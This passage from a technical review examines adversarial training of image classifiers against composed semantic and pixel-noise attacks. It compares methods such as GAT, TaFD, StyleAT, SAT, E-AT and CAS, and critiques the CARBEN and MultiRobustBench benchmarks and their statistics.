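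The classifier must still respond to real evidence. Xie and colleagues express this as a requirement that $g$ have a component of at least $C$ along some useful direction. If lengths are ordinary Euclidean ones and $\varphi$ is the angle between that direction and the colour directions, the shortest possible gradients are

$$\lVert g\rVert = C \quad\text{without colour robustness},\qquad \lVert g\rVert = \frac{C}{\sin\varphi}\quad\text{with it}.$$

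The colour-robust gradient is 15% longer at 60 degrees and twice as long at 30 degrees. A classifier that ignores colour must rely more on the remaining evidence, which makes it more vulnerable to pixel noise.

The argument explains the direction of the trade-off better than its size. It assumes small changes, but GAT's hue range covers the whole colour circle, and the proof leaves out the L-infinity norm. Tests on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, do show a sharp trade-off. Xie and colleagues trained two existing methods on both noise and colour attacks. One kept 25.5% accuracy under noise but 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE, while the other kept 4.7% under noise and 30.3% under ACE.

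Their own method, TaFD, reached 13.6% and 37.4%. It relies on noise mostly changing fine detail, while colour attacks change broad areas. A small network predicts which kind of attack a picture has undergone and sends it to one of six specialised sets of weights. Xie and colleagues tested each attack alone. Composed attacks could be hard for TaFD to handle, because a picture with both a hue shift and noise has features of both, and TaFD would still send it to only one set of weights.

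### Merging a noise branch with a composed branch

The closest successor to GAT tries to keep both kinds of robustness by training two copies of a network. 刘 (Liu), 杨 (Yang) and colleagues (2025), in *元微调对抗训练* ("Meta Fine-Tuning Adversarial Training"), started both copies from AT-EDM, a CIFAR-10 classifier that learned to resist noise with the help of generated pictures. One copy continued to train on noise with the TRADES loss. The other trained on all six components in random order, as in GAT-f. A third set of weights $\theta_g$ slowly followed a mixture of the two:

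$$\theta_g \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_g + (1-\tau)\left(\beta\,\theta_1 + (1-\beta)\,\theta_2\right), \qquad \tau = 0.995.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are running averages of the weights in the noise and composed copies. The noise copy's share of the mixture, $\beta$, fell from 1 to 0.4 over ten passes through the data, and both copies restarted from the mixture every five passes. Half of the training images came from an image generator.

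The table compares the merged classifier with its starting model and with GAT-fs. The noise column uses ten-step PGD.

| Classifier | Noise alone | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-EDM | 74.5% | 23.6% | 7.0% |
| GAT-fs | 49.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| 刘 and colleagues | 72.1% | 68.2% | 23.0% |

Merging nearly closed the gap in noise robustness. The merged classifier had 67.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.5% on clean images. But under all six components it beat GAT-fs by 0.8 points, or eight of the 1,000 images Liu and colleagues tested. A much larger network raised accuracy under all six only to 23.7%.

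If noise and semantic changes caused errors independently, accuracies of 67.0% and 68.2% would leave about 49% of images correctly classified under both. The merged classifier's accuracy was less than half of that. For the GAT-fs ResNet-50 of Hsiung and colleagues, the same calculation gives 34%, but the measured accuracy was 21.8%. Good scores on the two kinds of change separately are therefore weak evidence of good accuracy on the sequence. The noise copy learned to resist noise around normal images, and this seems to carry over poorly to images that semantic changes have already altered.

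刘 and colleagues also ran a near-replication of GAT. They trained GAT-f on a WideResNet-28, which is slightly shallower than the network Hsiung and colleagues used, and it kept 15.2% under all six components instead of 20.1%. The shallower network, the different training set-up or the smaller test could each explain part of the gap. GAT-f took 75 hours on one Nvidia A100, and the merged method took 5.2. Both need a robust model to start from, though, and 刘 and colleagues estimate that AT-EDM took more than 500 hours on an A100.

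### Other image tasks

Some related methods compose changes that have no simple formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains one network to imitate changes in brightness and another to imitate changes in contrast, then runs the second on the output of the first to produce SVHN training pictures with both changes. The order is fixed and a single parameter controls both networks, so the method covers fewer combinations than CAA. *PBCAT* (2025) applies composite adversarial training to object detection, where the attacker places patches in the scene.

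The most recent extension, *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), defends face recognition systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Its attack, BoundStyle, encodes a face as a list of numbers that the image generator StyleGAN3 can turn back into a picture. It then adjusts the numbers, within a limit $\beta$ on the total change, until the system no longer matches the face. The edits look like changes in age, pose or lighting.

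The StyleAT defence trains on three versions of each face: the original, the BoundStyle edit, and the same edit with pixel noise of up to 24/255 added. The third version is a composed attack that always applies the semantic change before the pixel noise. To save time, training uses only three steps of BoundStyle and two of PGD.

Shapira and colleagues tested a ResNet on two face datasets, LFW and VGG-Face, at several attack limits. DiffPrivate is a different editing attack that StyleAT did not use in training.

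| Attack and limit | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 30.3% | 41.9% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

Unlike GAT on CIFAR-10, StyleAT improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, and some of the gain carried over to an attack not used in training. At the highest limits on VGG-Face, however, the gain was about one pair of photographs out of 156. People also found faces much harder to match at those limits, so some of the remaining failures may be edits that changed who the picture seems to show.

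Shapira and colleagues found that adding noise after the edits in StyleAT training changed accuracy under BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction, but raised accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points. They also found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise alongside its visible edits, which in effect makes it a composed attack. They did not measure accuracy under the sequence StyleAT trains on, a BoundStyle edit followed by adversarial noise.

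Training each network took four days on eight Nvidia A5000 processors, plus about nine processor-days to prepare the faces. This is feasible for a research group, but the computation required limited the tests to 372 pairs of photographs in total.

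## Experiments on training with one attack at a time

GAT takes a lot of compute because every training picture passes through all six component attacks. Training would take much less if each picture needed only one attack. The classifier would then learn from some rotated pictures and some noisy ones, and might still recognise a picture that an attacker has rotated and then added noise to.

Nothing guarantees this. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's output scores for picture $x$, and suppose the attacker applies attack $A_1$ and then $A_2$. By the triangle inequality,

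$$\lVert h(A_2(A_1(x))) - h(x)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(A_1(x)) - h(x)\rVert + \lVert h(A_2(A_1(x))) - h(A_1(x))\rVert.$$

Training on $A_1$ tends to keep the first term on the right small. The last term is the effect of $A_2$ on a picture that $A_1$ has already altered. Training on $A_2$ limits its effect on ordinary pictures, but this training never applies $A_2$ to altered ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the robustness carries over.

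### Cheaper ways to cover many attacks

The average objective of Tramèr and Boneh requires adversarial examples from every attack for every batch, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, needs about as much computation. It computes a separate gradient for each attack and, where two gradients conflict, removes the part of each that opposes the other before updating the weights.

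Sampling methods run only one attack per batch. Madaan, Shin and Hwang introduced the simplest, stochastic adversarial training (SAT), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020). SAT picks an attack uniformly at random for each batch. A fixed cycle takes the same amount of compute but goes through the attacks in a set order.

E-AT, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, trains most often on the attacks that the classifier handles worst. Dai and colleagues, who use the same rule for attacks that appear over time, define the probability of choosing an attack as its recent average loss divided by the sum of these losses over all attacks. If the losses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, E-AT has a 60% chance of using the first attack for each batch.

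Croce and Hein designed E-AT for L-infinity and L1 noise. Ren Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 in their 2024 work on several kinds of pixel noise. The E-AT classifier had much higher accuracy than one trained on L-infinity noise alone under L1 noise (49.8% against 16.6%) and L2 noise (49.1% against 29.7%), but lower accuracy under L-infinity noise (44.1% against 49.0%) and on clean pictures (79.3% against 85.0%). Its union accuracy over the three kinds of noise was 41.1%. The published union accuracy for the L-infinity classifier, 21.9%, must be an error, since it can't exceed that classifier's 16.6% accuracy under L1 noise.

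### How training on one attack affects the others

Alternating between attacks only works if training on one doesn't undo what the classifier learned from another. In their 2026 work on 21 attacks, Wang and colleagues measured this effect for 11: L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise, wood-grain patterns, elastic warping, pixelation, snow, striped Gabor patterns, JPEG compression, blur and fog. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L-infinity noise and fine-tuned it separately on each attack for three epochs (passes through the training data), then recorded the change in accuracy under all 11 attacks. This gave a matrix of 121 changes.

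Training on the three kinds of pixel noise improved accuracy under most of the other attacks, but training on most of those attacks reduced accuracy under noise. Among the noise attacks, training on L-infinity noise somewhat improved accuracy under L2 noise, while training on L2 noise reduced accuracy under L-infinity noise. Gabor patterns were among the most useful attacks to train on and improved accuracy under several other kinds of attack. Training on JPEG compression reduced accuracy the most.

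The changes add up to −0.355, so three epochs of training on an attack lowered accuracy by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points per entry. Training on pixelation lowered accuracy even under pixelation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to instability early in fine-tuning. They also describe the fine-tuning as sequential. If each stage started from the previous stage's final weights, the entries depend partly on the order of the stages.

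All 11 columns of the matrix are single attacks. Adding columns for sequences, such as fog followed by noise, would require no further training and would show which kinds of single-attack training help against sequences.

### A bound on parameter drift

Wang and colleagues blame these losses mainly on parameter drift, the distance that the weights move during training on one attack. They consider a classifier with weights $\theta_1$ after training on attack $p$. A short stage on attack $q$ then moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, in the direction that most reduces $R_q$, the expected worst-case loss under $q$. Let $R_{avg}$ be the average of $R_p$ and $R_q$. Expanding it to second order around $\theta_1$ gives

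$$\Delta R_{avg} \;\lesssim\; -\lVert\nabla R_{avg}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the gradients of $R_{avg}$ and $R_q$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of $R_{avg}$ in any direction. The first term is the gain from moving downhill, which grows with the distance. The second is the possible loss from overshooting, which grows with the square of the distance. The average loss therefore falls as long as $\psi$ is below 90 degrees and

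$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert < \frac{2\,\lVert\nabla R_{avg}\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

With a gradient of length 0.5, a curvature of 10 and an angle of 60 degrees, the weights can safely move by 0.05. At 84 degrees, the safe distance falls to about 0.01. The bound is conservative because the weights rarely move in the direction of greatest curvature. It also ignores terms beyond the second order. Wang and colleagues suggest ways to estimate the three quantities but give no measured values, so the bound explains the losses in the matrix but can't predict their size.

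If training on $p$ has converged, the gradient of $R_p$ is close to zero, so the gradient of $R_{avg}$ is about half that of $R_q$ and points the same way. The first steps on $q$ are therefore safe, and the harm comes from training on $q$ for too long. This supports switching attacks often.

The same expansion works with the loss under a composed attack in place of $R_{avg}$. A short enough stage of training on a single attack then lowers the composed loss whenever the gradients of the single-attack and composed losses are less than 90 degrees apart. Measuring that angle during training would give an early sign of whether single-attack training also helps against sequences of attacks.

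### Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

Wang and colleagues' Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide plays between the best machine so far and those that need more testing. In CAS, each attack is a machine, and the payout is the overall gain in robustness from a training step on that attack.

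Measuring that gain directly would require running every attack after every step, so CAS estimates it from the losses it records during training. The reward for an attack $v$ has two parts. One is how quickly the loss under $v$ itself has fallen over its most recent uses. The other credits $v$ with a share of the changes in the losses under other attacks:

$$R_v^{\text{tradeoff}} = \sum_{k\ne v} w_k\cdot\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\cdot\log\frac{L_k^{\text{prev}}}{L_k^{\text{curr}}}$$

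Here $w_k$ is the importance that the trainer assigns to attack $k$, $L_k^{\text{prev}}$ and $L_k^{\text{curr}}$ are the losses at the last two uses of attack $k$, and $n_{v,k}$ is the number of times CAS ran attack $v$ between those uses. Suppose the loss under fog fell from 1.0 to 0.8, and between those two measurements CAS ran ten steps on other attacks, four of them on snow. The logarithm is $\ln(1.0/0.8) \approx 0.22$, and snow receives four tenths of this, about 0.09, multiplied by the weight of fog.

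This way of assigning credit is crude. Every attack in the interval gets credit in proportion to its number of steps, even one that made the classifier worse against fog. The two losses also come from different batches, so part of the change is due to chance.

CAS raises each attack's score by a bonus that shrinks the more the attack is used. It then draws the next attack at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. After 2,100 steps, the bonus is 0.78 for an attack used 25 times and 0.39 for one used 100 times. An attack with a reward of zero has a base score of 1, so rarely used attacks get a noticeable but moderate boost.

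Wang and colleagues also prove that this kind of training converges, with an error proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The proof relies on a form of strong convexity that neural networks don't satisfy. This assumption also implies that the same weights are best for every mixture of attacks CAS uses during training, so it rules out much of the conflict that CAS is meant to manage.

### Results on 21 attacks

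The main experiment covered 21 attacks: L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise; 17 changes such as fog, blur and warping; and PPGD, which limits the change in perceived similarity. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues took a small network already trained on L-infinity noise and fine-tuned it for ten epochs with each method. They set the strength of most of the non-noise attacks so that the starting network classified 20% to 60% of pictures correctly. The average gives the three noise attacks the same total weight as the other 18. The times are averages over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

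| Method | Clean | Average robust | Noise | Other attacks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90% | 33.51% | 31.13% | 35.88% | – |
| Fixed cycle | 82.92% | 51.23% | 53.95% | 48.51% | 2,375 |
| SAT | 84.62% | 51.41% | 53.81% | 49.00% | 2,387 |
| Average objective | 84.56% | 51.46% | 53.47% | 49.46% | 47,241 |
| E-AT | 83.56% | 51.50% | 52.86% | 50.14% | 2,391 |
| CAS | 85.26% | 51.79% | 52.91% | 50.67% | 2,408 |
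| PCGrad | 84.44% | 52.07% | 53.78% | 50.36% | 47,824 |

Fine-tuning on all 21 attacks raised average robust accuracy by about 18 points, while the choice of method changed it by less than one point. CAS beat SAT by 0.38 points, about the size of the variation between repeated runs of either method. The methods differed most clearly in speed, with CAS coming within 0.3 points of PCGrad in a twentieth of the time.

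The schedule mattered more on SVHN, where Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to snow, blur and fog. CAS averaged 57.76%, compared with 55.91% for SAT and 53.03% for the fixed cycle. Without the trade-off part of the reward, CAS fell to 55.77%, so nearly all its advantage over SAT there came from tracking how attacks affect each other.

Average accuracy over single attacks can look good even if the classifier gets almost every picture wrong under at least one of them. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L-infinity noise, with a penalty for unstable outputs, and tested it under 12 attacks. Its accuracy averaged 51.6%, about the same as CAS, but it got only 8.4% of pictures right under all 12. Wang and colleagues trained CAS on every attack they tested, so its union accuracy may well be higher, but they report only averages. By the containment argument, compositional robustness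 can't exceed union accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran each of the 21 attacks separately and list composite perturbations as future work.

### What a classifier forgets when attacks arrive over time

To simulate attacks that appear after a model's release, Dai and colleagues introduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 one at a time: L2 noise, the pixel-shifting attack StAdv, L-infinity noise and the recolouring attack ReColor. They first trained the model on L2 noise, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each time they added an attack.

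The experiments compared fine-tuning on only the newest attack with E-AT's rule, which also revisits earlier attacks. The third version in the table adds adversarial L2 regularisation (ALR), a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's output scores from those for the unaltered image. "Union" covers the attacks known at that stage.

| Attacks known | Newest only: StAdv | Union | E-AT rule: StAdv | Union | E-AT rule with ALR: StAdv | Union |
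|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.1% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 69.7% | 48.2% | 69.8% |
| + StAdv | 54.5% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 48.1% | 65.1% | 55.8% |
| + L-infinity | 11.2% | 8.0% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 61.6% | 35.7% |
| + ReColor | 3.9% | 2.5% | 44.8% | 29.4% | 58.5% | 34.9% |

When trained on only the newest attack, the classifier lost nearly all its robustness to StAdv within two stages. Its accuracy under L2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5% during the StAdv stage, but recovered to 70.5% after training on L-infinity noise, a closely related attack. Training on older attacks again prevented most of the forgetting, and ALR prevented more.

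ALR also gave 48.2% accuracy under StAdv before the classifier had trained on it, so robustness can carry over to an unfamiliar attack. To explain this, Dai and colleagues offer a theorem that bounds the gap between a classifier's losses under two attacks by the sum of the distances that each can move the output scores, plus a term for sampling error. The theorem would also apply if one of the two attacks were composed, but the bound would then include how far the composed attack can move the scores, which training on single attacks doesn't control.

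The researchers also trained classifiers from scratch on all four attacks together. SAT reached a union accuracy of 30.8% in 13 hours, while the average objective reached 30.4% in 52 hours. SAT also matched the average objective in a fraction of the time in the 21-attack experiment. The worst-single objective reached 37.4% but took 61 hours. The staged method with ALR reached its 34.9% in 27 hours. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-category subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than training in stages.

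### Training on single corruptions and testing on compositions

The most direct evidence on whether robustness carries over from single changes to sequences comes from image corruptions, which don't adapt to the classifier. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on unaltered pictures and on pictures with one of six changes: altered contrast, blur, random pixel noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They tested the networks on pictures with two to six of these changes, in 160 combinations: all 30 ordered pairs, 40 sequences of three, and 30 each of four, five and six. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of handwritten characters and a set of faces of 388 people.

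Ordinary training on all seven kinds of picture gave nearly the same accuracy on single corruptions as on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell with each added corruption. It was still far above guessing for two corruptions and fairly good for three, but rarely better than guessing for five or six. So robustness to single corruptions carried over partially to short sequences but was mostly lost on the longest ones.

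Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a picture with six strong corruptions may no longer show anything recognisable. But lost information can't explain all the failures, because ordinary training didn't reach full accuracy on any pair of corruptions, including inverting the colours and rotating the picture by 90 degrees, which destroys no information.

Mason and colleagues tried to make the network respond in the same way to a picture whichever corruption it has. They used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the network's internal representations of different versions of the same picture, but this improved accuracy on compositions only slightly. Across the combinations they tested, stable responses to single corruptions mostly did not predict accuracy on compositions. In one example, a unit in the network had an average activation of 1.00 on unaltered pictures of its preferred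 category, 0.998 with altered contrast and 0.955 with blur, but only 0.638 with both.

A modular network did best in almost every comparison. Mason and colleagues trained it on unaltered pictures, froze its weights and then, for each corruption, trained a separate module inside the network to undo it. For a test picture with blur and inverted colours, they switched on the modules for those two corruptions. This requires knowing which corruptions the picture has, and an attacker wouldn't reveal that. The results also varied a lot between training runs, mainly because the procedure placed the modules at different layers.

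The test was easier than a composed adversarial attack in that every corruption had a fixed strength and nobody searched for the most harmful setting or order. But the changes were much larger than CAA allows, which rotates a picture by at most 10 degrees, for example. The decline with each added corruption is therefore good evidence that carry-over weakens as sequences get longer, but it doesn't show how fast it would weaken for CAA's components.

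### The missing comparison

No experiment described so far trains a classifier on CAA's components one at a time and then attacks it with all of them in sequence. Wang et al. and Dai et al. trained and tested on single attacks. Hsiung et al. tested on sequences, but none of their baselines was trained on the six components separately.

Their figures do show what such a baseline would have to achieve. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 under the five semantic components. If the ASR for combined attacks exceeds the sum of the single-attack rates, the excess comes from the combination, as in the earlier example with hue, rotation and noise.

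| Training | Sum of five single ASRs | ASR of the composed attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7% | 53.6% | 24.9 |
| L-infinity noise | 51.3% | 75.5% | 24.2 |
| GAT-f | 15.3% | 19.8% | 4.5 |
| GAT-fs | 14.9% | 18.8% | 3.9 |

For the first two classifiers, at least 24% of the initially correct pictures were still classified correctly under each component alone but misclassified under the sequence. For the GAT classifiers, the corresponding minimum was about 4%. Imperfect searches in the single-attack tests could inflate these figures, though probably not by much, because each semantic component has only one strength to tune.

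Training on the same components separately would probably bring the single-attack rates close to GAT's. It is unclear whether the difference in the last column would then be nearer 4 points or 25. If it were near 4, most of GAT's advantage would come simply from training on the components, and trainers could skip the composed examples.

The comparison would take little compute. SAT with seven attack steps per picture needs a sixth of GAT's 42, so a ResNet-50 that takes 16 hours to train with GAT-f should take roughly three with SAT. A second SAT run with six times as many training passes would match GAT's total number of attack steps and show whether composed examples help more than additional single-attack examples. Since carry-over weakened as sequences got longer in the corruption experiments, the test should cover every sequence length from two to six components.

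## Benchmarks of image classifiers

Most of these experiments used their own attacks, limits and baselines, so many of their results can't be compared directly. A benchmark fixes these choices for every classifier. Two public benchmarks cover several kinds of change to an image. CARBEN applies the changes in sequence to the same image, while MultiRobustBench applies each one separately.

### CARBEN

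In *CARBEN*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) introduced a website that demonstrates composed attacks and ranks classifiers by how well they resist them. They demonstrated it at IJCAI, an AI conference, in July 2022.

One part of the site shows the effect of attack order by letting visitors rearrange blocks labelled with the six components of CAA. After each step, it displays the picture and the prediction of a classifier trained on L-infinity noise. In one example, the classifier labels a warplane correctly through the first four steps, then predicts "wing" with 43% confidence after the fifth and 67% after the sixth. In another, the prediction for a lifeboat changes to "pool table" after the third step, then to "tub" and finally to "pencil box".

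Another part has a slider for the strength of each component and shows the predictions of three classifiers: an ordinary one, one trained on L-infinity noise and one trained with GAT. The noise always comes first, where it was usually less effective in the two-component experiments, so an attacker could probably do more damage than the sliders show.

The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and lists three robust accuracies for each classifier: under AutoAttack, under CAA with the five semantic components, and under CAA with all six. It ranks classifiers by their accuracy under all six, which is sensible because that accuracy could not exceed either of the other two if the searches were perfect. Under the rules, the attacker has white-box access. According to the instructions that Hsiung and colleagues published with their code, developers run the evaluation themselves and submit the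 results through a form, and the maintainers update the leaderboard after confirming the results. Developers are invited to submit new models, but there is no mention of new attacks in the instructions, whereas RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks that beat its own.

Hsiung and colleagues later published the same three scores for ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in their paper on GAT and its supplement. The table ranks the classifiers by CARBEN's rule and adds their accuracy under ordinary PGD noise. PAT trains against attacks bounded by visual similarity, and FAT trains on milder adversarial examples than usual.

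| Classifier | PGD noise | AutoAttack | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-fs, WideResNet-34 | 47.2% | 42.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |
| GAT-fs, ResNet-50 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| GAT-f, WideResNet-34 | 43.6% | 40.0% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| GAT-f, ResNet-50 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| L-infinity, ResNet-50 | 53.5% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| PAT (self), ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 30.2% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
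| PAT (AlexNet), ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 28.8% | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| AWP, WideResNet-34 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34 | 55.8% | 52.5% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| FAT, WideResNet-34 | 54.7% | 51.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |

The ranking clearly separates the GAT classifiers from the rest. It is weak evidence for the order of the last three, whose scores differ by 0.2 points, about as much as a single classifier's scores varied between repeated runs.

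### The rank-correlation argument

The main argument for CARBEN is that a good rank on RobustBench doesn't imply a good rank under composed attacks. Hsiung and colleagues took the top ten models on RobustBench's L-infinity track for CIFAR-10 and ranked them by AutoAttack and by CAA. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 when CAA used the five semantic components and 0.38 when it used all six components.

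These are Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If no models tie, the formula is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two positions. For ten models, a correlation of 0.38 means that the squared differences add up to about 102, so a typical model moved about three places. Two random rankings would give a sum of 165 on average, or about four places.

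The later paper labels the figures differently. In it, Hsiung and colleagues report correlations of 0.16 between random-order and scheduled-order CAA, 0.36 between random-order CAA and AutoAttack, and 0.38 between scheduled-order CAA and AutoAttack. The 0.38 is compatible with both papers, but their descriptions of 0.16 conflict. The earlier description is more plausible, because a correlation of 0.16 between random and scheduled orders would mean that two versions of the same attack rank models almost independently. In the later paper's own results for 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, however, the two versions rank the classifiers the same way under the semantic components, apart from one tie.

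Ten models are too few to establish much about either correlation. With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 in size to differ from zero at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.35 to 0.82 for the correlation of 0.38 and −0.54 to 0.73 for the correlation of 0.16. The rankings could therefore be unrelated, mildly opposed or in fairly strong agreement. Hsiung and colleagues don't name the ten models or report a significance test in either paper.

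Using only the top ten also tends to weaken a correlation, because their AutoAttack scores are more similar than those of the whole leaderboard. If the relationship were linear with a correlation of 0.8 across all models, and the top ten's scores varied only 30% as much as those of all models, the expected correlation among the ten would be about 0.37. Near-zero scores under all six components would weaken the correlation further, since small measurement errors could then reorder the models.

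The sign of the correlation can depend on which models are included. Across the ten classifiers in the table, the rank correlation between scores on AutoAttack and on all six components is −0.41. Adding the two ordinary classifiers from the same experiments, which score zero on both, raises it to 0.19. A convincing test would use a large, complete set of models. Bunzel counted 98 on this RobustBench track, enough for a correlation of about 0.2 to be statistically significant.

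Individual comparisons support CARBEN better than the correlations do. For example, AWP beats GAT-fs under AutoAttack but loses to it under all six components, and both gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. The four classifiers trained only on L-infinity noise rank in exactly the opposite order under AutoAttack and under semantic attacks. This reversal is only suggestive, because it has a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random and one of the four classifiers uses a different network.

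### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues designed MultiRobustBench for developers who don't know every attack that their classifier will face. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The environment sets the attacks $K$ that can occur after release and the attacks $K_{\text{learner}}$ that the developer knows about. It also sets a tolerance $\gamma$.
2. The developer trains a classifier using only the attacks in $K_{\text{learner}}$.
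3. The developer wins if the classifier's error under $K$ is at most $\gamma$ times the lowest error that any available classifier could achieve. Otherwise, the attacker wins.

$K$ and $K_{\text{learner}}$ are called knowledge sets. A developer has full knowledge if the two sets are the same, partial knowledge if they overlap but differ, and no knowledge if they have nothing in common. For example, a developer has no knowledge if they train against faint noise and the attacker pastes patches onto pictures. Each strength counts as a separate attack, so the sets also differ if the developer trains on L2 noise with a limit of 0.50 and the attacker uses L2 noise with a limit of 0.51.

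The benchmark covers nine types of attack: L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, the recolouring attack ReColor, the pixel-shifting attack StAdv, elastic warping, two attacks on an image's JPEG encoding, and an attack limited by perceived similarity. Each type has 20 strengths, which gives 180 attacks. Dai and colleagues ran all of them on 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers, for 2,880 evaluations. Each classifier had trained on some of the attacks or none of them.

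Raw accuracies would be hard to combine, because some of the attacks are much stronger than others. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a classifier's accuracy by that of a specialist, a small ResNet-18 trained directly on the attack in question. They call the result a competitiveness ratio and summarise it in two ways:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\times \mathbb{E}_{P\in K}\!\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right] \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\times \min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

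Here $\text{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of classifier $h$ under attack $P$, and $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the specialist's accuracy, averaged over three training runs. Suppose specialists reach 70% accuracy under L2 noise and 40% under warping, while a general defence reaches 63% and 4%. The general defence then has 90% and 10% of the specialists' accuracy, so its average score is 50 and its worst-case score is 10. A large network can score above 100 if it is more accurate than the small specialist.

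A third score, the stability constant, measures how sharply a defence's accuracy changes between an attack that the developer knew and another of nearly equal difficulty. Difficulty is the specialist's error rate, which may differ by at most 3 percentage points between the two attacks. If the specialist error rates are 30% and 32%, and a defence's accuracy falls from 68% under the first attack to 40% under the second, the ratio of the change in accuracy to the difference in difficulty is 28/2, or 14. The constant is the largest such ratio over all eligible pairs, so a lower value is better.

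The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The 3.30 is a ratio, although the 2024 position paper by Dai, Xiang and colleagues seems to cite it as an accuracy. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, even the best of the 16 defences got at most 3.3% of pictures right under at least one attack. Random guessing among the ten categories would get 10% right under any attack. Dai and colleagues conclude that every defence does worse than guessing in the worst case.

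The minimum over 180 attacks is a harsh measure because a single bad result determines it, and because it compares each defence with a specialist prepared for the exact attack being tested. But outliers don't fully explain the low scores, since all 16 defences did poorly against attacks that move pixels. The highest average ratio that any of them reached over the 20 strengths was 38.48 for elastic warping and 50.35 for StAdv.

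The average and worst-case scores also rank the classifiers differently. The three with the best worst-case scores came fourth, fifth and sixth on average score and had the lowest clean accuracies. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues added a million generated images to the training data of a ResNet-18. Its average score rose to 69.14, higher than any on the leaderboard, but its worst-case score hardly changed. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic warping. Both changes would look like improvements on a leaderboard that reported only average scores.

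### Single attacks and the cost of adding sequences

MultiRobustBench tests union robustness, since it applies only one attack to each picture. Its worst-case score is slightly higher than true union accuracy because it uses the same attack for the whole test set. By the containment argument, a defence's accuracy under a sequence that includes its worst attack at the same strength cannot be higher than under that attack alone. The 16 defences would therefore also score close to zero under such sequences. Adding sequences to the benchmark would provide little more information about the defences' worst case, but more about weaker attacks, under which their accuracy could still fall.

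Adding sequences to the benchmark would require much more computation. Nine types of attack form 72 ordered pairs, and with 20 strengths for each member, every classifier would face 28,800 combinations instead of 180. For 16 classifiers, that is 460,800 evaluations. Calculating the ratios would also require training a new specialist three times for every combination. Longer sequences would add even more runs, since the nine attacks have 362,880 possible orders even at a single strength. Dai and colleagues already describe running time as a limitation that keeps them from testing ImageNet or very large networks.

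Giving both members of a pair the same strength level, from 1 to 20, reduces the computation to 1,440 evaluations per classifier, which is still eight times the present number. CAA reduces it further by searching for the strengths and order instead of listing them. One run covers all sequences within the chosen ranges, but the score depends on how good the search is.

### Objections to CARBEN's design

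The same researchers designed CARBEN's test and GAT, which trains on the test's six components within the same ranges. In MultiRobustBench's terms, GAT is a full-knowledge defense, and the other classifiers in the table are partial- or no-knowledge defenses. The 15-point gap between the weakest GAT classifier and the best of the others mostly measures the benefit of training on the test's own components and ranges.

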